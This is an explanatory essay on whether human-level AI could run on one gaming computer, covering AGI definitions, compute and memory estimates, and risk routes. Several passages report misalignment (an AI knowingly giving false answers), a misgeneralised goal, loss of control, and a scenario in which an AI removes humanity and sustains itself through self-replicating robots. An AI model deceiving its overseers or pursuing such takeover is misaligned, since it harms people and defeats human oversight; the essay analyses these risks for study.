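# General AI on an ordinary computer: what would prove the claim, and what it would change about the risk

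## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, unlike one that only plays chess or only translates. The companies trying to build AGI use data centres full of specialised chips. Suppose someone claims to have AGI running on a home desktop computer with a single gaming graphics card. They say the program can do any intellectual task that a person can do, and that it can draft a contract, find the fault in a piece of software, plan a laboratory experiment or learn a card game from its rulebook about as well as a competent adult.

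The claim raises three questions, which people often run together:

- Is the system general, or is it good at a collection of tasks that merely looks broad?
- Does it matter that the system needs so little hardware?
- Does capability alone make a system dangerous, or must it also act on its own, or have goals?

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. A program that only finds security holes in other people's software would not be general, but it could still do damage from a home computer. A fully general system might run offline and only answer questions about gardening. Generality alone is also not enough to change a society. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists further conditions: the technology must keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. Cheap hardware most obviously affects how the technology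 spreads.

### A word with no agreed test

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace a human mind in almost any operation. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and add that the field still has no clear framework for measuring progress towards AGI.

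The meaning of AGI has since narrowed. In 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the change in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Researchers took up the term around 2000 because they thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as chess. The older ambition had included physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. When robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, physical tasks dropped out of the common definitions, and AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A desktop computer with no body could qualify only in that narrower sense.

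*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several definitions of AGI that companies now use. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. The paper also cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, a test that a program on a hobbyist's desktop would fail however capable it was.

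Even a modest-sounding definition leaves a lot open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" and points out that it does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Rival definitions can therefore return different verdicts on the same system. Aguilera Briones tried five families of definition on the claim that the AI of 2024 and 2025 was already AGI, because it beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. (Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it.)

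Some of the confusion about AGI comes from treating breadth and level of ability as one scale. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser explained in September 2026 that the two are separate, after OpenAI suggested that its new Astra model might be AGI. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions and has not arrived by others. Some researchers reject the concept outright. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. So there is no standard test for a claim of AGI on a home computer, and the claim means little until the person making it says which definition they are using.

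### Why running a model is cheap when building it was not

A present-day AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Most of them represent the strength of a connection between two units in a network loosely modelled on neurons. A fairly short program combines the parameters with what the user types to produce a reply.

Training sets a model's parameters. The model makes a prediction about some text or image, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly, and this repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs),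 which are related to the card in a gaming computer. Inference is the use of the finished model.

The difference in cost is easiest to see in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers; total FLOP measures the work in a computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a standard model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the usual rules of thumb are

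training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

inference ≈ 2 × N FLOP for each token read or written

Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A gaming card that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 570 years to do this. Generating a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, which is less than a second of arithmetic on the same card. In practice it takes several seconds, because the card must also read the parameters from its memory for every token. The developer has to train the model only once, and anyone who later gets a copy of the file only has to run it.

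The computation needed to run a model has grown lately because many current models are reasoning systems, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. On a home machine, a reply with 50,000 tokens of working takes fifty times as long as one with 1,000.

On a home computer, memory is often a bigger obstacle than speed. For a model to run fast, its parameters have to fit in the graphics card's memory, typically 16 to 32 gigabytes. The memory they need, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits each, 30 billion parameters need 60 gigabytes, which is too much. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits, the same model needs 15 gigabytes and fits, with some loss of quality because four bits can distinguish only sixteen levels and each parameter has to be rounded to one of them. A model with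 a trillion parameters would still need 500 gigabytes at four bits.

A computer's owner can run a model on it only if they can get the file of the model's parameters. Some developers keep their parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish them, and anyone can download, run and alter the resulting open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it where nobody is monitoring.

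A model by itself only turns input into output. To carry out a task over many steps, it needs a harness, the software around it that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model, handles its requests to use tools and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. An agent is a model in a harness, and the Anthropic article stresses that testing an agent means testing both parts together.

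The same model can look much more capable in a good harness than in a poor one. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for this difference to concluding that someone has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. But a harness on a home computer can also send hard questions to a much larger model in a data centre, and the results then don't show what the home computer can do by itself.

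### Two versions of the claim

A person could have come by such a system in two quite different ways.

In one version of the claim, an individual or a small group has found a new kind of algorithm. The programmer John Carmack is a well-known proponent of this idea. *The code for AGI will be simple* (Clark, 2022) quotes his prediction that the code will run to "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions", which one person could write. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, Carmack, who was working on AGI independently, gave a 60% chance of initial success by 2030. A short program can still take a lot of computing power to run. The code behind today's models is small next to the parameters it produces. Some people, such as the early AGI researcher Joscha Bach, think the system itself should also be small. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a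 human, would have read far less and would learn much better. If someone found a method like that, the training calculations above would no longer apply, because they describe current methods.

In the other version, which involves no such discovery, large laboratories develop a capability at great expense, and then they and others fit it into smaller and smaller models. Methods for this include quantisation and distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have distilled highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. General improvements in method also help, and the research group Epoch AI estimates in its *capabilities index* that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price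 of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes this to competition and better chips as well as better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, leading performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

The two versions of the claim call for different checks. If the system is a compressed model, an outsider can ask which model it was made from and compare the two. The home version should be weaker, since distillation needs an existing teacher model and so cannot by itself advance the state of the art. Other people can probably download something similar too. If the system uses a new algorithm, there may be no related model to compare it with, and nobody else may have it. Unless the inventor shares the code, outsiders can judge the system only by its behaviour.

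### How such a system could do great harm

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the routes to severe harm by who or what is at fault. Three of their groups are the main routes to catastrophe:

- Misuse: a person deliberately directs the system to do harm, as when a hacker has it help attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for instance by giving convincing answers that it has the information to recognise as false.
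- Accident: the system causes harm without registering that it will, like an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

Shah and colleagues add a fourth group, structural risks, for harm that arises from how many people, organisations and systems interact, when no single one is at fault. They also warn that the groups overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human. Reducing one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a system which reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do something terrible.

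Running the AI on a home computer changes who can prevent harm. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent, and several of their defences, such as monitoring users and restricting access, rely on a developer who controls how users reach the model. At home, the user may also be the developer, or the developer may be a company that published the model's parameters and no longer controls their use.

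Whether a given system could take one of these routes depends on four factors: capability, autonomy, goals and access.

Capability is what a system can do when someone asks it to and equips it properly. Autonomy is how far it acts over many steps without a person directing or approving them. OpenAI's definition of AGI includes autonomy, as did the one in Goertzel's book, which required a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control", but Google's does not. Judging whether capability alone is dangerous requires separating the two, because under OpenAI's definition a system that only answered questions would not count as AGI, however good its answers were.

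Goals are the outcomes that a system steers towards. The user or the task may set them, or training may instil them by mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the coin was moved, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Goal" in this sense describes behaviour and does not imply that the system is conscious or wants anything. Burnell and colleagues draw a related distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do, and a test of the first does not measure the second.

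Access means the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, money, passwords or laboratory equipment, and permission to use them. The owner of a home computer decides most of this, and may do so carelessly. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that provides the access and the opportunity. In a case of misuse, the user can supply the harmful goal, direct each step and provide the access.

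## The thought experiment of human-level AI on one gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work on the same principles as the brain, thinks a home computer could probably run AGI. If so, an inventor's claim to have done it cannot be dismissed on the grounds that no home computer is powerful enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time, with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 graphics card, could run human-level AI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

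Byrnes's 75% estimate supposes that someone already knows how to build such a system, and that researchers have had about three years since the method became widely known to make it run efficiently. It is therefore not the chance that anyone will build one. The estimate is for running the finished system, and he leaves training to a short note at the end. But he sets a very high bar for "human-level". The system must be as good at inventing new science and technology as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science.

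### The calculation

Whatever computation a human brain performs is enough for human-level intelligence, so an estimate of it gives an upper bound on what a computer needs. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next through connections called synapses. Byrnes takes the brain to have about 10¹⁴ synapses, each passing on between one spike every ten seconds and one every second:

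10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second

If a computer can reproduce the effect of each event with about one FLOP, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The RTX 4090's published speed is 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just short of the top of that range.

Byrnes thinks that even this overstates the need, perhaps by a factor of 100, and uses a pocket calculator to explain why. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator's chip multiplying the same numbers, but this takes orders of magnitude longer because the simulation has to track thousands of components. Copying the brain neuron by neuron would be wasteful in the same way. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. Emulators good enough to play its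 games worked on 25-megahertz PCs, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful one struggled to get it to full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which has a thousand times the console's clock speed.

An engineer can ignore a calculator's transistors because the engineer knows that the chip multiplies. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the brain, which weakens the analogy. Only someone who had already discovered how the brain works at that level could use the saving, and Byrnes admits that he does not justify the figure of 100. But his total does not depend on the saving. He reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s without it and treats it as a safety margin.

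His memory estimate starts from language models. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores the sort of thing a language model also stores, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would compress to about 100 GB, and he guesses that it holds a hundred times more of this material than any person does. That leaves about 1 GB, or roughly 10¹⁰ bits, for a tenth of the cortex. The whole cortex would then hold ten times as much:

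10¹¹ bits ÷ 8 = 12.5 GB

Byrnes rounds this to 10 GB, which is also how much a person would store at 100 bits per second for 25 years. The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory and can read 1,000 GB per second, so it could read through 12.5 GB of knowledge 80 times a second. Oddly, the estimate implies that the brain would be using a thousand synapses for every bit. Byrnes suggests this is because synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact needed in a thousand different calculations might need a thousand synapses.

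In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the memory figure. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes put that at about 3 GB of compressed text, and possibly much more, and said he was now comfortable only with an upper limit of about 100 GB, which is four times what the card can hold. He kept his 75% estimate, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size. But his original argument that everything fits easily on the card no longer works unless the true figure is well below the new limit, or most of the knowledge can stay in the computer's slower main memory until the system needs it. Byrnes had given some reason to expect the second possibility. People often need reminding of things they know, so a brain seems to leave most of its knowledge dormant at any moment.

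He also conceded that he had confused the amount of information a brain has stored with the memory it needs in order to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them false, until the evidence favours one. Byrnes regards learning on the job as essential to real AGI, so a home system would need some of that extra memory. He guesses that tracking these explanations matters in fewer than 1% of synaptic events and that a compact store would be enough for the rest. It is hard to know how much weight to give this guess, because nobody has found the algorithm.

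### Why other estimates differ

Byrnes adapted his method from a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%. Twelve RTX 4090s running at their published speed would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

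Carlsmith's main method gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low end matches Byrnes's, but the high end is a thousand times higher. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), explains the difference: he allows for up to 10¹⁵ synapses and up to 100 FLOP for each event, while Byrnes uses 10¹⁴ and one. Byrnes traces the higher synapse count to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that rounded up several quantities at once. His case for a single FLOP is weaker, because it rests partly on one model of cortical neurons in which the relevant parts do little more than simple logic.

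Other estimates based on the brain vary much more widely. One method estimates how much computation it would take to replace the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, and scales that up to the whole brain. Using an old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, Carlsmith gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Using recent neural networks that predict the retina's output, he gets 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He gives these figures less weight, partly because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

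Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but someone may know how to do it with fewer. He also warns that a figure in FLOP/s does not show which real computers would suffice, because it leaves out memory capacity and how fast memory can be read. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapse strengths. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

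When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was much higher, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 3,600 gaming cards, for a system five years after the first such system was demonstrated. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who posed the question in *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), accepted as human-level a full emulation of a brain, an AI that passes a strong Turing test (a demanding test of whether judges can tell it from a person), or one that matches human intelligence.

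It seems strange that an easier target should need thousands of times more computing power. Byrnes guesses that the forecasters were imagining the methods of the day scaled up until they met that target. He thinks that matching von Neumann requires new ideas, which would also let the system run on far less computing power. If he is right about the forecasters, the gap comes from a disagreement about how much better AI methods can get and has little to do with the brain.

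At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, said in a conversation quoted by Byrnes that he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually fitted AGI onto a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either remark. One critic pointed out that processing live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is more than the 286 can manage. Byrnes adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory. He doubts that this can hold enough knowledge to get by in the world, and the chip is too slow to recompute what it cannot store. These objections look decisive against the 286.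 They are weaker against the 1995 computer, but nobody can check what people could achieve there in a thousand years.

### Is there much room to improve on the brain?

Byrnes's and Yudkowsky's arguments both depend on software doing the brain's work with less machinery than the brain uses. Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neuroscience and graphics-card programming, doubts that it could use much less. His *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that the brain is already close to a limit at which a designer can improve one quality, such as speed, only by giving up another, such as low energy use. Evolution searched for good designs for hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar ones in separate lineages, and AI researchers have since rediscovered them. A design many times more efficient would have to be far enough from these designs that both evolution and the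 researchers missed it.

Cannell estimates the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 400 RTX 4090s. He accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second but thinks a graphics card would need perhaps 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to match it. The brain is a sparse network, in which each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. A graphics card reaches its published speed only on dense tables of numbers, so most of its arithmetic on a sparse network would be for connections that do not exist. A reader who replied to Byrnes reached a similar conclusion by considering memory speed. Processing 10¹⁴ events a second requires reading about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, a hundred times what the card can manage.

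| Estimate | FLOP/s | Equivalent in RTX 4090s | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 | One FLOP per synaptic event |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 12 | Allowance for more synapses and more complex events |
| Cannell | 10¹⁶ | 120 | Cards waste arithmetic on sparse networks |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 | Probably the methods of the day, scaled up |

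According to Byrnes, Cannell, who had also read a draft of the post, objected that squeezing the brain's knowledge into a few gigabytes would greatly increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes answered with another comparison to GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimated that one pass forward and back through the model takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, while the language-related tenth of the cortex would use about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much, in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. The reader who had raised the memory problem replied that a pass through GPT-3 is closer to 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which makes the two about equal given the uncertainties. The reader added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text.

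The answer seems to depend on that last point, and nobody knows what the surplus of synapses is for. It may be what lets people learn from so little data, in which case a system that has to work out unfamiliar problems may need a similar surplus, and one graphics card looks too small. Or it may only make up for slow and unreliable cells, in which case a computer can do without it. Byrnes lowered his odds slightly after Cannell's comments, but he worried most that researchers might miss some principle that lets the brain run on so little computation, and reach human level by brute force instead.

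The hardware is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a claim of AGI at home, but it is no reason to believe the claim either, because every estimate in the table is for a computer that already has the right software.

### Why the number of cards matters

Byrnes gives four reasons the answer matters. The first is about monitoring. Some people hope that regulation and surveillance will stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI, and that hope is more plausible if the system needs thousands of specialised chips in one place. By early 2023 Nvidia had reportedly sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to individuals, and proposals that restrict large computers would not cover those cards.

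Whether regulators could control training instead depends on how much more computing power training takes than running the trained model. Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about twenty times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For language models, he cites an estimate that the same ratio could be several hundred million. If the ratio for AGI were near twenty, anyone who could run it at home could also train it there. Only a few organisations could train it at the larger ratio, but Byrnes expects the finished parameters to leak eventually, and altering a trained model takes far less computing power than making one.

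His second reason is about whether an AI could survive without people. An AI that wanted to wipe out humanity would have to keep its own power and chips running afterwards. Byrnes imagines a single server with a solar cell and one remotely controlled robot, which builds a second robot from salvaged car parts, and the number of robots keeps doubling. This plan would fail if each robot needed 10,000 high-end graphics cards to control it. Cheap hardware therefore makes this catastrophe easier to carry out, but it still requires an AI that wants to remove people and a robot that can do the repairs.

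The third reason is feasibility. Byrnes points out that in 2023 anyone could rent eight data-centre graphics chips for under $10 an hour. Even if his estimate were ten times too low, the world could run as many von Neumann-level AIs as it liked, each for about that price. This answers people who believe that AGI will never matter because running it would take an impossible amount of computing power and electricity. It is probably his most secure point, because it holds whichever side is right in most of the disagreements in the table. At Cannell's figure the system would cost more but be far from impossible.

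Byrnes's last reason is the computing power already in place, often called a hardware or compute overhang. If the method for AGI is discovered late, there will already be many fast chips that can run it immediately. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that earlier AGI might be safer because the overhang would be smaller. But if one gaming card is enough, the overhang has existed for years, and building AGI sooner would not prevent it.

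### Bigger machines and earlier machines

One objection is that a larger computer will always run a smarter system. If a gaming PC can match von Neumann, a data centre can far surpass him, so the careless owner of a home AGI would face much stronger systems run by more responsible people. On this view, the balance of power matters much more than the level a home computer can reach.

Byrnes replies that starting a pandemic or wrecking an ecosystem takes a certain level of ability, no matter how capable everyone else is. Stronger systems would protect people only if their owners used them to make the world more resilient, and he doubts that they would. He compares this to gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many clever people and powerful institutions could work to stop that research, but most of them work on other things.

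The reply is strongest for harms like a pandemic, where one success is enough and vaccines take months to reach people. It is weaker where the side with more computing power can act first, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before a smaller system can exploit them. It also assumes that the home system can get laboratory work done, which depends more on access than on intelligence.

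A second objection is that the first AGI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster, and that home versions will come later, when people already have AGI to help them cope. Byrnes disputes that the first AGI will need so much hardware. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on enormous ones, so a startup or a university group might find a much better method and develop it to human level on the computers it already has. He adds that people shouldn't put off thinking about the problem because AGI might help with it later.

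Even if the premise is right, the delay may be short. In a later post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), Byrnes accepts an estimate that the computation needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold each year, mainly because developers distil large models into small ones. At that rate, a system that first needed 1,000 gaming cards would need only one after a little over six years, or sooner if the cards improved. The computation needed for training may fall even faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a level others have already reached will fall about twentyfold over the coming year, with an 80% range of twofold to two-hundredfold. The second objection therefore gives people some years to prepare, and how much it reduces the risk depends on how they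 use that time.

### A breakthrough by a small team

In June 2025 Byrnes made a stronger claim in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He expects a small group with a new method and little equipment to produce an AI that rises rapidly from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning far better than people at working things out in almost every field. "Foom" is slang for this rapid rise.

His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and the same design has learned to farm, write software and build rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple and very general way of learning must exist. He believes that language models lack it and will never reach superintelligence, however large they get. He expects that once somebody finds it, going from the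 first impressive system to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years.

If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and governments would gain little from monitoring every large data centre. Competing AIs would also offer little protection, because Byrnes expects the first superintelligence to appear before the new method is in wide use, when it would have no rivals near its own level. He thinks the new method is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, but says that nobody really knows.

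The scenario requires an AI that takes little computation to train as well as to run. Byrnes thinks that about one gaming card would be enough for both, and that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model from that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP. An RTX 4090 at its published speed would need more than seven years. But Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would finish in about three weeks. A small company could easily afford that, and regulators probably wouldn't notice. Cannell estimates that training would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, for which the single gaming card would need between 380 and 38,000 years.

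Byrnes argued that such a method could exist even though an industry spending billions had not found it. He granted that sudden, overdue breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but named some, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a $1 million prize for a proof. A problem can stay unsolved for a long time despite such an incentive even if its answer isn't complicated, he argued, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover. He expected language models to help in the search for a new method only as everyday research aids, like a search engine. If they discovered it themselves, he thought the world afterward would be just as dangerous.

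Some experimental evidence also counts against the small team. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier finding that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measured how much computation each one saved. Together, the innovations they tested reduced computation by less than a factor of 10. Adding others from the literature brought the total reduction at small scale to less than a factor of 100.

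Most of the remaining gain appeared only with more computing power. The largest part came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In the experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain. They attributed 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better rule for dividing computation between a model's size and its training data. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more computing power over smaller ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this conclusion. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with restricted access to chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8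 million chip-hours, about a tenth of what a comparable Meta model used. But its most effective innovations work best at large scale, and the training would still have taken a single chip over 300 years.

Byrnes draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. If improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of ten, as he estimates, researchers got close to the best possible version of the transformer soon after its invention. A new method might mature just as quickly. He does not call this strong evidence, and it is a single case. The experiments cannot rule out his scenario, because they measured improvements within a family of methods that he expects somebody to replace. But they do show that recent history gives a small team little reason for optimism.

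In a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made what may be the best case against the scenario. He argues that a new method will work badly before it works well, and that developers will combine the early versions with language models and run them on enormous clusters. He therefore expects someone to use a far larger computer to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core does not guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern language models, which took many years to develop. He also estimated that programs that learned the board game Go by playing against themselves needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one.

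Byrnes answers that an early version will attract little notice if it can only do what language models already can, and that by the time it can do more, the work is almost finished. Another reader objected that evolution works in small steps, each useful by itself. If the brain's method consists of, say, twenty innovations, a machine with only some of them should already be useful, and people would have warning. A further reply gave the example of the steam engine, which engineers developed from cruder engines that worked, though someone copying a modern one may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

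This disagreement affects how to assess someone's claim to have AGI at home. If Greenblatt is right, weaker versions of the method should already be running on large clusters, and an outsider can ask where they are. Byrnes expects no such precursors, so their absence would be only weak evidence against the claim, and a sceptic would have to test the system itself.

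## What a home computer can run in late 2026

Anyone with a good gaming computer can already run a model that writes software, interprets pictures and works through multi-step tasks. Large companies release these models with open weights. Someone who claims to have AGI at home should at least show that their system beats these free models on the same machine.

Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, is a good example. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, it has a permissive licence, which lets people use it, alter it and build products on it without paying.

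### Fitting it on the card

At exactly four bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 13.5 GB. Real four-bit files are slightly larger, because they also store the scaling factors that turn the rounded numbers back into approximate originals. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter:

27 billion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 14.6 GB

Some versions keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. If that raises the average to five bits per weight, the file is about 17 GB.

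Besides the parameters, the card has to hold supporting software and a cache of intermediate results for all the text in the session, so that the model doesn't have to process that text again for each new token. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a cache covering 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the software. With the 14.6 GB file, the total is just under the 24 GB on an RTX 4090. The 17 GB file also fits, but leaves only about 5 GB for the cache.

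Reasoning models often write far more than 8,000 tokens. Assuming an older type of model, Epoch AI estimates that the cache for 20,000 tokens would take about 16 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card that also holds the model. Newer designs need much less memory for the cache.

The card's memory also limits its speed. Qwen3.8-27B uses all of its parameters for every token, so the card has to read the whole file each time, at the RTX 4090's 1,000 GB per second:

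1,000 GB per second ÷ 14.6 GB per token ≈ 68 tokens per second

That is around 50 English words per second, much faster than anyone reads. The actual speed is lower because the card must also read the cache, and a full 7 GB cache reduces the limit to about 46 tokens per second. The 17 GB file has a limit of 59 tokens per second before counting the cache.

These speeds are close to what a paying customer gets from a data centre. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 64 tokens per second on commercial servers (*Qwen3.8 27B*). But the model is wordy, and it averaged 28.8 minutes per task in the company's tests, against a median of 15.6 minutes for similar models. At 64 tokens per second, 28.8 minutes is about 110,000 tokens. A home computer running day and night near its top speed could complete perhaps fifty such tasks a day.

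### How good it is

Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. In August, the programmer Simon Willison called the model "truly astonishing" because of this score. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 52. Two models much too large for a gaming card, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion, were only one point ahead. A commenter in anana_'s forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* wrote that an earlier model of the same size, Qwen3.6-27B, had scored 38.

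Artificial Analysis has since replaced the tests in its index with harder ones, so the same model now scores 20. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Qwen3.8-27B does worse on unfamiliar puzzles than the models it matched on a broad index in August. The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Qwen3.8-27B at 87.5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro score between 90% and 91%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scores 42.4%, compared with 59.6% for Luna and 61.3% for DeepSeek.

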